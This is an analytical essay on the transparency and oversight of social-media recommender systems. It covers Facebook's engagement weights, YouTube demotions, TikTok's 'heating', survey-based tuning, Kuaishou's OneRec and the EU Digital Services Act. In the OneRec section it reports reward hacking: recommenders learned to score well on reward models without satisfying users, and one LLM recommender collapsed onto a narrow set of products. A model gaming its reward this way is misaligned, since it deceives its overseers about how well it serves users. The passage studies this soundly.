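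The staff who set the weights had little more than a month to do it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes a note from December 2017 in which they explained their method. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that it mattered more who responded than how. The staff also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. They settled on these values for the first half of 2018:

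| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A response counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols or, in a message or reshare, a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 points for an event reply instead of 15, but the two accounts otherwise agree.

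Facebook did not set the numbers from the survey alone. Many people said they placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw resharing as between the person doing it and that person's friends, yet a reshare with a few words added still got 30 points. Burrell, by then research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research seemed quite limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and had tested three versions on some of its users before the launch.

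This is close to the record that Kroll wants companies to publish, whatever its quality. The staff had written down their assumptions, their evidence and how they chose the weights. Facebook could have released it in 2018 without explaining anything about neural networks.

Employees also wrote down what went wrong. In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and found the same problem at other publishers. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had complained that the new formula rewarded divisive posts, though he had an interest because his company depended on Facebook for traffic. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that the change had led a Polish political party's social media team to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, by the team's own estimate.

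Facebook's staff had some idea of which part of the formula was responsible. That part gave a post extra points if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. After meeting Zuckerberg that April, she wrote that he was open to testing the extension but would not launch it if it lowered MSI by much.

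### The weight on anger

Emoji reactions were worth five points before MSI. Facebook had introduced "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as alternatives to a like, and from 2017 it counted each as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), an employee playing devil's advocate asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

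Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, followed the argument inside the company over the next three years. In 2019 data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Staff proposed lowering the weight of several reactions, but the company dropped a plan to do this worldwide at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that Facebook had decided not to treat one emotion differently from another. The weights changed as follows:

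| Date | Like | Love, sad | Haha, wow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last change was partly about public relations. The formula was secret, but staff were already thinking about how it would look if it got out. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they had discussed with the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable" for anger.

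Critics thought the coverage was misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that Facebook had given all five emojis the same weight, which a reader could easily miss under a headline about points for anger. A commentator at the Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so it did far more to promote posts. Merrill and Oremus's own figures support this. In a typical week, according to a 2020 document, people clicked "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, that would be 55 billion points for love and about 2 billion for anger.

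The critics are right that Facebook did not single out anger for extra weight, but the totals don't show how the weight affected political posts. A photo of a new baby might collect thousands of loves without competing with a news story for the same place in anyone's feed. If two news stories were otherwise equal, a 2% chance of an angry reaction would add 0.10 to one story's score, as much as a 10% chance of a like, and could place it above the other.

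Facebook's own results are better evidence than either calculation. After it set the anger reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so the anger change may not account for all of the reduction.

Oremus answered the criticism by saying that the bigger story was how arbitrary early decisions, made for business reasons, become the status quo. That seems to me the right reading of the documents, or at least of the years between the first warning and the last cut.

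Engineers can know a weight without knowing what effect it will have. Narayanan thinks they have very little control over the effects of their algorithms, even though the algorithms are easy to understand. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 because viral posts contained so much harmful material, but it left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this helped posts designed to start arguments. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how MSI might backfire. Companies therefore have to measure the effects, and they rarely share the results. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two studies that major platforms had published on what their algorithms do.

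### The tool that employees missed

One of the Facebook Papers is titled "'Understand This Post's Ranking' — How I Miss Thee!" Its author laments the loss of an internal tool that helped employees understand how a post was ranked, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Some of what a company cannot explain today may therefore be something it could once explain, at least in part, before it stopped maintaining the means to do so.

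The tool's explanations may have been incomplete. A screen listing each predicted response and its weight would be very useful to an engineer, but it wouldn't explain the predictions. Cameron and colleagues also found that employees themselves considered ranking far too complex.

The leaked documents also need careful interpretation. A former employee told Platformer, in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that many are casual posts on an internal message board, often by people with no part in the decisions they discuss. One employee's lament is weak evidence of why the tool disappeared. The 2017 note on the weights is stronger evidence because the staff who wrote it were reporting how they had set them.

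Other documents are about whether to tell users about demotions. Gizmodo's *7 Things We Learned From the Facebook Papers* (2022) quotes an employee who wrote in September 2020 that people "fail to understand the idea of demotions out of context", however Facebook framed it. The employee called the concept "too complex" and doubted that more openness would make demotions seem more legitimate. This is an example of Burrell's opacity from lack of technical knowledge. This difficulty may justify not publishing a general essay on demotion, but a notice attached to someone's own demoted post would supply the missing context.

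In another of the documents, Facebook's staff set out product changes that would make the company more open about demotions. A further one considers how open to be about them in the Global South, and Cameron and colleagues summarise its answer as "not very!" Whatever its reasons, Facebook had information about demotions that it could disclose, and it was deciding how much to share in different countries.

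### Reasons for secrecy

Facebook has often said that publishing its formula would show people with bad intentions how to exploit it. It may have reason to worry, because until 2020 even a one-character comment counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted comments such as "yes" or a full stop to push posts up the feed.

But they worked this out without a published list, and so did the political parties, some of which had staff watching what Facebook rewarded. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Secrecy kept the numbers from ordinary users but did much less to stop professionals. Publishing the numbers would still help manipulators who had not yet found a weakness, and save the others some time.

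In an article on Twitter's code for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan does not think the risk of manipulation justifies secrecy in principle, because engineers can detect manipulation and make the system more resistant to it. That takes staff, and Twitter had just lost many of its engineers. The argument for secrecy is stronger for the classifiers that detect spam and abuse, because a spammer with a copy of one could rewrite a message until it passed. Knowing the weight of a like does not make manipulation that easy. Twitter withheld even the code for training most of these classifiers. Narayanan still considers this a serious gap, because platforms increasingly use such classifiers to demote posts without telling anyone.

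Trade secrets are a weaker reason for opacity. The major platforms' recommenders are much alike, and their engineers describe them to one another at conferences. Kuaishou and YouTube have both published papers on their newest systems. Narayanan concludes that openness carries no competitive risk. That may be too strong, since a rival could learn something from weights that were set through years of testing. But the papers show that companies will share a great deal with other engineers. Users want to know different things, and companies have less reason to tell them. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds to cars, as Narayanan does, and notes that the safest design is not always the most profitable. If a company published its weights, its trade-off between safety and profit would be easier to see.

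Privacy is the best reason for withholding trained models and the data behind them. Both come from records of what people watched and liked, and can expose private facts, such as that someone has a new baby. Neither a list of ranking weights nor a list of the kinds of data that go into the model contains anyone's history.

Companies already publish some of this. In 2023 Meta released 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram. They describe how its systems rank content and, according to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), "some of the predictions" the systems make. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) said the company shared many details, and called the system "incredibly complex, with many layers". Facebook did not publish the weights when Merrill and Oremus were writing in 2021.

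*Better Feeds* (2025), an expert-group report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms disclose their weights, their input data and the measures they use to judge whether a feed is good for people in the long run. The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) argues that detailed enough disclosures would let outsiders compare designs across platforms and over time. X's two published lists of weights already allow a comparison over time.

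### Two posts and a known formula

Suppose that Facebook had published all its MSI weights in 2018, and that a user could also see the model's predictions. Two posts are candidates for the user's feed. One is a cousin's photo of a new baby. The other is a complaint about parking charges from someone whose only connection to the user is a local group, so that post's total score is multiplied by 0.5. The probabilities in this example are invented.

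| Response | Points | Baby photo: chance | Adds | Parking post: chance | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 8% | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 1.10 | | 2.75 |
| After multiplier | | × 1 | 1.10 | × 0.5 | 1.38 |

The parking post comes first. A user who knows the weights can work out that the photo would have come first if a comment had been worth 15 points instead of 30, since the photo would have scored 0.95 and the parking post 0.78. Facebook's decision about comments was therefore a cause of what this person saw, and the company could have disclosed it at any time.

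The user still doesn't know why the model put the chance of a comment at 8%. They may often argue about parking, they may reply to neighbours about anything, or they may never have done either but have a history like that of people who do. All three would give the same score, so the formula doesn't show which is true. The difference matters because the user might get rid of such posts in the first case by staying out of arguments about parking, but not in the third.

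Narayanan accepts that published weights leave such questions open. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes a researcher who thought that even the trained models and their data would not be enough, and that outsiders would probably have to test the whole system.

Kroll could answer that nobody forced Facebook to use a model whose predictions are so hard to explain. That is true, but this choice differs from keeping a known weight secret. Facebook could publish the weight with little downside, while replacing a learned model with something simpler, like the EdgeRank formula its staff once wrote by hand, could make the feed worse for users. A Facebook employee wrote that usage "immediately drops" wherever the company turns ranking off. But that compares a ranked feed with an unranked one, so it is weak evidence of how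 much users would lose with a ranking simple enough to explain.

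## The case for human review and feedback-based tuning

Even if Facebook had published every weight, its users would not have known why the model estimated an 8% chance of a comment on the parking post. The companies that run recommender systems mostly work as if they don't need to know either. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have shown what it does for patients. An operator can likewise have people judge what a feed shows, ask users whether they liked it, and adjust the system until the answers improve. On this view, explaining each recommendation would be useful, but operators keep the system within acceptable limits through human review and user feedback.

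The strength of this case depends on what the people involved see. A rater may judge one video out of many thousands, and a manager may see only a table of averages, while software makes the decisions in between.

### From a rater's opinion to a demotion

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would cut recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The videos would stay on the site, and YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content.

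Human review begins with raters around the world, whom YouTube calls external evaluators. They judge videos against public guidelines. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, each video gets up to nine opinions, and some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors who give guidance on videos about medical treatments.

Several raters are better than one because raters make mistakes. If each of nine raters were right 70% of the time and they erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But raters who follow the same guidelines don't err independently. If a guideline is unclear about satire, most of the nine may misjudge the same joke, and adding a tenth rater would not help.

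YouTube's engineers then train classifiers on the raters' consensus, and these models help assess hundreds of thousands of hours of video every day. A judgment about one video therefore affects many others that no rater has watched. When a classifier marks a video as probably borderline, the system recommends it less. People could not approve each of these decisions, because watching 200,000 hours of video once would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, and giving every video nine opinions would take 225,000.

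A classifier for rare content will wrongly flag many videos even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 videos are borderline, and that the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It classifies about 99% of the videos correctly. But it flags 450 borderline videos and 995 others, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. This is a good reason to demote flagged videos rather than remove them. It also means that a creator who complains of unfair treatment may well be right.

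By autumn 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline and harmful videos. It reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when it had recommended them from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure compares a 28-day average in September and October with the level in January, when the programme began. This large fall did not require anyone to explain individual recommendations.

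But the figure covers only one way of reaching such videos. If these recommendations had accounted for 60 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing, and the 40 hours from searches, subscriptions and links had stayed the same, total borderline viewing would have fallen by 42%. YouTube also has to decide which videos are borderline before it can add up the hours, presumably with the help of the same raters and classifiers. Any video they missed would be absent from both the January and October figures. Demotions can also fail outright, as Facebook's did in 2021.

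On a page from 2021 or later, YouTube still relies on the 2019 result and still puts borderline content at a fraction of 1% of what people watch. It now describes the result more loosely, as a 70% fall in watch time on recommended content from unsubscribed channels, without limiting this to borderline videos. It also reports that watch time of borderline content from recommendations fell in other markets. A percentage from 2019 is weak evidence about YouTube's current recommender, which uses a language model to retrieve some of its candidates.

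Language models have also begun to do some of the labelling at X and Meta. An operator can give such a model the written guidelines, whereas a conventional classifier needs many examples labelled by raters. Raters can then spend their time checking a sample of the model's labels.

The percentage of videos on which the model and the raters agree can be misleading. A model that labeled all 100,000 videos in the example as not borderline would be right 99.5% of the time. To show that a language model can replace raters, an operator would need to report both the share of borderline videos it catches and the share of videos it flags that are actually borderline.

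### Promotion by hand

Human judgment can promote posts as well as demote them. Since 2017 YouTube has given priority to sources it considers authoritative, including the Guardian and Fox News, in search results and "watch next" panels about news. Software applies this rule to each video based on its source. An operator can also have staff review individual posts, such as those that many users have reported or whose audience is growing quickly, and decide whether they should keep spreading.

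TikTok's staff have gone further and chosen videos to make popular. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed the practice, which employees called "heating". According to a summary in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, staff could pick a video and have the system put it into people's "For You" feeds until it reached a certain number of views. Employees of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and contractors also had a say in what to promote. TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It also said that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion in that country.

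Forbes reported that heated videos got 1% to 2% of all daily views, while TikTok's spokesperson said they made up about 0.002% of the videos in "For You" feeds. Both figures could be true if the spokesperson was counting videos rather than views. A heated video would then get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one, which is plausible for a tool meant to make videos go viral. If the spokesperson was counting every time a video appeared in someone's feed, the figures conflict, unless TikTok's figure covers only the United States.

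Some employees misused the button to heat their own accounts or those of their spouses and people they knew, and one video heated this way got more than three million views. Forbes's sources also said TikTok had used heating to attract influencers and brands it wanted to do business with, which may have put others at a disadvantage.

With heating, a person decides that a video will have a large audience, and the software chooses only which users see it. Such promotion is unusually easy to explain, since the company could say who chose the video and why. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating "would be a first step". The misuse of heating is a problem for the wider case for human review, because the people who adjust a feed need supervision too.

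### A few survey answers, applied to everyone

Raters can judge whether a video comes close to breaking the rules, but not whether a particular viewer was glad to have seen it. Platforms have mostly inferred that from engagement. Narayanan explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a company wants people to be happy and keep coming back, but has no good way to connect the choice of one post with its long-term results, whereas it learns at once whether someone watched or liked the post. Surveys measure satisfaction more directly because viewers report it themselves. YouTube lists survey answers along with likes and dislikes as signs of whether viewers enjoyed a video.

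Few viewers answer satisfaction surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) describes one at Kuaishou. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the player, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Because the question interrupts people, the app shows it on only about 0.5% of views. Viewers respond fewer than 2% of the times it appears, which gives fewer than 100 answers per million views.

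Engineers train a model on these answers to predict how other viewers would respond. Each training example pairs the platform's data about the viewer and the video with the viewer's answer. People who like woodworking videos might, for instance, tend to be satisfied with slow repair videos and dissatisfied with pranks, even though they watch both to the end. The model can learn this pattern and apply it to a woodworking fan who has never seen a survey. The system then predicts an answer for each candidate video and includes it in the video's score.

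At TikTok, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula as

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ + (scores for likes, follows and other responses)

Each q is the predicted probability of one survey answer, and each w is that answer's weight. The weight must be negative for an answer such as "I don't like it" to lower the score. TikTok also asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. People who answer "no" or "only for 18+" can then choose a reason, such as hateful, violent or sexually suggestive content, and the model predicts each reason separately. The viewer receives the eight to ten videos with the highest scores.

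Yu and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by blanking them out and measuring how much accuracy the model lost. Language, region and device mattered most. A video may therefore rank lower in someone's feed partly because people in the same region with the same kind of phone objected to similar videos.

People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. In an invented example, 2,000 people see a survey about a video, and half of them are keen on surveys while half are reluctant.

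| | Keen | Reluctant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Liked the video | 800 | 400 | 1,200 (60%) |
| Answered | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Answered that they liked it | 80 | 4 | 84 (76% of answers) |

Of the people who answered, 76% liked the video, but only 60% of the whole group did. Yu and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. They use a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer, largely from how many surveys that person has submitted before, and in training they weight each answer by one divided by that probability. In the example, a keen person's answer counts 10 times and a reluctant person's 100 times. That gives 80 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 1,200 likes out of 2,000, which is the correct 60%.

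Weighting works less well than the example suggests, because ten answers now stand for a thousand reluctant people. If one of the ten had been different, the estimate would have moved by five percentage points. The method also assumes that people who answer feel the same way about a video as similar people who don't. If viewers skip the survey because the video annoyed them, weighting can't correct for their missing answers. Kuaishou surveys only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, which makes the answers better informed but leaves out people who swiped away at once.

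Even good answers can have little effect on a model that also trains on vast numbers of clicks and viewing times. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data cannot change. They then take pairs of videos, one with a better survey answer than the other, and train the main ranking model to prefer the better one. The quantity that training minimises is

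L = L(behaviour) + λ₁L(survey) + λ₂L(pairs)

where each L measures one kind of error. Engineers choose λ₁ and λ₂, so people still decide how much a stated opinion counts against observed behaviour.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports how accurately Meta predicts whether a video matches a viewer's interests. Meta asks some viewers to rate the match from one to five, and weights the answers to correct for non-response. Only 48.3% of the videos that its older rules identified as matches actually matched. A model trained on the survey raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. More than a third of the model's positive predictions are still wrong, which is a good reason to give the videos it identifies only what Meta calls "a modest boost".

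All three companies report that their feeds improved. In a test on more than 10 million users, Meta got 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones. In Kuaishou's week-long test in two parts of its service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. After TikTok launched its model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

TikTok's result is small but the most convincing of these, because reports and dislikes are separate from the survey. Meta and Kuaishou measured satisfaction by asking the same kind of question they had used to train the model, and a model can learn to get better answers without making people much happier. Li and colleagues checked their survey against behaviour and found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the video, which suggests people answer sincerely. But a survey is most useful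 when answers and behaviour disagree, and an overall correlation doesn't show which is right in those cases.

Engagement rose along with user satisfaction in the Meta and Kuaishou tests, so neither company had to trade one for the other. Facebook did face that trade-off in 2020, when Zuckerberg would not accept a large fall in meaningful social interactions (MSI).

### Rewards in place of weights

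Kuaishou's engineers steer OneRec, the company's generative recommender, with rewards instead of weights on separate predictions. The model first learns to reproduce what Kuaishou's older recommender showed people. Then engineers repeatedly pick a random 1% of users, have OneRec generate 512 video recommendations for each, and have a reward model score every one. Training makes OneRec more likely to recommend videos with high scores and less likely to recommend those with low scores. People decide what the reward model should value, but they don't have to look at any of these videos.

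Its main output is a preference score, or P-Score, which the *OneRec Technical Report* presents as an improvement on adding up predictions with hand-set weights. A network produces one number, p, for each user and video, and engineers train it on all the recorded responses at once, with a weight on each type. The weights have not gone away, though. If the network fitted its data perfectly, the training formula in the report would make its output

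p = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each pₖ on the right is the true probability of one response and wₖ is its weight. This is the usual weighted sum divided by a constant. A real network will depart from it, perhaps for the better, but Kuaishou could still publish the weights.

The training algorithm, Early Clipped GRPO, compares each video with the others generated for the same user. A video with reward r gets an "advantage" of

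A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

If four videos have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.19. The advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training raises the probability of the last video and lowers those of the first two. The algorithm limits the size of each step and applies an additional limit to videos with negative advantages, because large steps for these videos can make training collapse.

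But lowering the probability of poor videos had the side effect that more than half of the codes OneRec generated no longer matched any real video. The team added a reward for valid codes, after which 95% were valid.

Staff can also use rewards to enforce a policy. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed people a larger share of clips from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repackage other videos. The team set a maximum share for these clips and, whenever they exceeded it, multiplied their reward by a factor between 0 and 1. The clips' exposure fell by 9.59%, while viewing time held steady. Because this form of demotion takes place during training and ends up in the model's parameters, a log of one recommendation would not show how much the policy had affected it.

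In a week-long test on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou's main app, OneRec alone kept people in the app about as long as the old system did, but got 2% fewer likes. When the reward model also chose among OneRec's videos before users saw them, time in the app rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%.

A system can also learn to score well on the reward model without satisfying users, which researchers call reward hacking. In one experiment, the OneRec team rewarded the system for a high predicted chance that people would watch its videos. One training method raised this prediction by 5.6% more than another, but added only 0.04% to the time people spent in the app. The team blamed a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

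*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes a more serious case. Researchers trained a recommender on scores from a second, conventional recommender, and it began recommending a narrower range of products. The scores had seemed sound. When the conventional recommender ranked beauty products directly, it put 3,407 different products in first place across users. Its top ten included the right product for 7% of users, against 1.3% when everyone got the same list. Training on random rewards did not cause a similar collapse. A reviewer who checked only the scores would probably have approved them, because the problem appeared only once another model trained on them.

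Kuaishou's next version can learn from viewers' actual reactions, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Because people spend more time on longer videos, the system compares each viewing time with the same person's times for videos of similar length. Viewings in the top quarter on this measure count as +1, a "dislike" counts as −1, and everything else counts as 0. Comments fell by 5% when the training data came only from the older recommender, but rose by 6% when the data included reactions to OneRec's own choices.

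The team then compared this reward with the reward model and with a mixture of the two. These are the changes in the main app relative to the first version of OneRec:

| Reward | Time in app | Likes | Comments | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.27% | +6.6% | +15.5% | +12.0% |
| Viewers' reactions | +0.30% | +2.4% | +0.9% | +0.8% |
| Both | +0.28% | +7.0% | +8.8% | +5.3% |

This is good evidence that people can steer a recommender whose parameters they can't read. Time in the app barely differed between the two rewards, but comments rose about sixteen times as much with one as with the other. The result is weaker evidence that steering improves the feed for users. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, rewards based on real feedback avoid reward hacking. They do avoid the reward model's errors, but viewing time is still only a stand-in for satisfaction. The "dislike"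 is the only part of this reward in which viewers state an opinion.

A more recent design restores some of the separate controls that engineers lost. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a version for Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, with extra output modules for viewing time, sharing and new videos. Each module has its own quota of candidates, and a conventional ranking stage follows. In a week-long test, time spent in the app rose by 0.37% and the measure for new videos by 2.09%. Quotas are much easier to discuss than parameters, and a regulator or member of the public could understand them.

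### Tests before launch

Most of these results come from randomised tests, which operators run before releasing a change to everyone. The test in Brazil randomly assigned 7.32% of devices to the new version and 14.64% to the old one. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. This is true even if nobody understands how the model works, so these tests are the best support for the operators' case.

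The tests include many users because the effects they measure are very small. *PROMISE* (2026) reports on a new way for Kuaishou's generative recommender to search for videos. The company gave it to 5% of users, about 20 million people, and compared them with another 5% for seven days. Total time in the main app rose by 0.121% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.20%), or about four seconds per hour of use.

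Someone can approve such a launch from a table of averages without looking at anyone's feed. An average can hide a group of people for whom the feed got much worse. The table also shows only what the company has chosen to measure, and the main results in *PROMISE* are all about time. Meta's test of its survey model covered more, including violations of the platform's rules, which fell by 0.34%.

A week is also too short to show whether people will tire of a feed or come to regret the time they spend on it. To measure these slower effects, an operator can keep a holdout group, a small random set of users who go without a change for months or years. Twitter created such a group in 2016 when it left 1% of users on its old feed.

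But a holdout group can't show how creators respond to a change in the feed. After Facebook began to reward comments in 2018, a Polish party's social media team made more of its posts negative. People in a holdout group would have seen those posts too, since a party writes for its whole audience and doesn't know who is in which group. Comparing the holdout group with other users would have missed this change, even if it had made both groups' feeds worse. Facebook could have launched the formula in one country first and watched what parties there did. The result would have been much less certain, though, because Facebook would have been comparing a few countries that differ in many other ways instead of millions of randomly assigned users.

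## The case for legal duties and outside scrutiny

A company that tests its own feed also decides what to measure and whether to act on the results. Facebook kept giving angry reactions extra weight after its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation, and the public learned of this only from leaked documents. Supporters of regulation conclude that operators shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. The comparison with lithium partly supports them, because a drug company has to show its trial results to a regulator before it can sell the drug, but in most countries a platform can launch a new ranking formula without showing its test results to anyone.

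According to *Regulating high-reach AI*, platforms' terms of service have hampered independent research into the risks of social media. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, accept that privacy, security and trade secrets are legitimate reasons to withhold some information, but think much of the resistance to disclosure is about "avoiding embarrassment". They also warn that outsiders would learn little from the code alone. A feed can put a high weight on one type of post and still show little of it, because few people write such posts. Outsiders therefore need data on what people saw and experiments to find out what caused it.

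Users, governments and researchers need different information. Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, sorted European proposals into notices for users, audits by government, and data-sharing with selected researchers. Leerssen thought all three were useful, but also thought lawmakers had neglected a fourth option, data that anyone can use. Only a few researchers are selected, and they need someone's permission to see the data.

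### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022 and has applied it in full since February 2024. The Act imposes some duties on all online platforms except those run by small companies, and more on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Under Article 34, these very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider the design of the recommender system. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. These measures can include testing and changing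 the recommender.

If these rules had existed in 2018, Facebook would probably have had to assess its "meaningful social interactions" formula before launching it. A regulator could have asked for the assessment and its supporting documents, which a platform must keep for at least three years, and compared them with what Polish parties did next. The Act would still have left Facebook to decide how many points to give a comment.

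A European board of national regulators reports each year on the risks that platforms identify. Its second report found that recommenders can foster addiction-like behaviour and expose children to dangerous viral challenges, according to The Brussels Times' *EU report warns online platform design is driving harms for children*. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of breaking the Act with its recommender, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. If the finding stands, the fine could reach 6% of ByteDance's annual global revenue, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

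Article 37 adds a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the platform chooses and pays. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. It gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt an implementation report that sets out its response. The platform can reject a recommendation if it explains why. It must send the audit and implementation reports to regulators and publish them within three months of receiving the audit.

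An operator could formally meet all these duties without changing much. It writes its own risk assessment and can remove confidential material from the public versions of that assessment and the audit, although regulators get the full text. Before the Act took effect, Stray and colleagues noted that it required audits without setting standards for auditors. The Act let the Commission add detailed rules later, but an auditor who checks only that a risk assessment exists will not notice if the assessment is poor.

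Audits also cost money, and the Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. The Act caps this fee at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, so a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. The Act does not cap the cost of preparing assessments and answering requests.

Article 40 goes furthest towards outside scrutiny. On request, a very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender to the Commission or to the regulator in the country where it has its EU base. Kroll wanted companies to publish much the same information, but under Article 40 only officials receive it.

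The same article lets approved researchers request data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, so someone who only wants to understand their own feed doesn't qualify. A platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. Platforms must also give researchers outside universities access to public data under somewhat looser conditions, and the Commission cited this duty when it fined X in December 2025. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes researcher access as a further layer of scrutiny, beyond risk assessments and audits, that auditors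 can draw on.

These powers raise fears of censorship, because much of the content that worries regulators is legal. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could describe misinformation or an unpopular opinion, and a platform facing a large fine may demote both. Article 35 requires platforms to consider freedom of expression and other rights when choosing their measures, but leaves them to decide how to balance these concerns.

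Article 36 gives the Commission a more direct role. During a serious threat to public security or health, it can require platforms to curb their contribution to the threat, possibly by changing their recommenders. The Commission needs a recommendation from the board of national regulators, must publish its decision, and can impose the requirement for only three months at first. The platform chooses the specific measures. These limits matter, but a government still gains some influence over ranking when it may most want to control the news.

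### What a platform must say about one post

The user who saw a complaint about parking above a cousin's baby photo might ask why. Article 27 requires every platform it covers to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. The description must "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service", including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The platform must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters and put the controls where the feed appears.

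A platform could probably comply with a sentence such as "We show you posts you are likely to comment on, and count comments more than likes because we want to encourage conversation." The user would learn something true and useful, but not that a comment was worth 30 points, that the model estimated an 8% chance that they would comment, or what in their history led to that estimate.

The words "to the recipient" do not promise each user an individual answer, because the explanation belongs in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone. By contrast, Article 26, the Act's rule on advertising, requires information "for each specific advertisement presented to each individual recipient", in real time and directly from the advertisement. Lawmakers could have required an explanation for each ordinary post too, but they did not.

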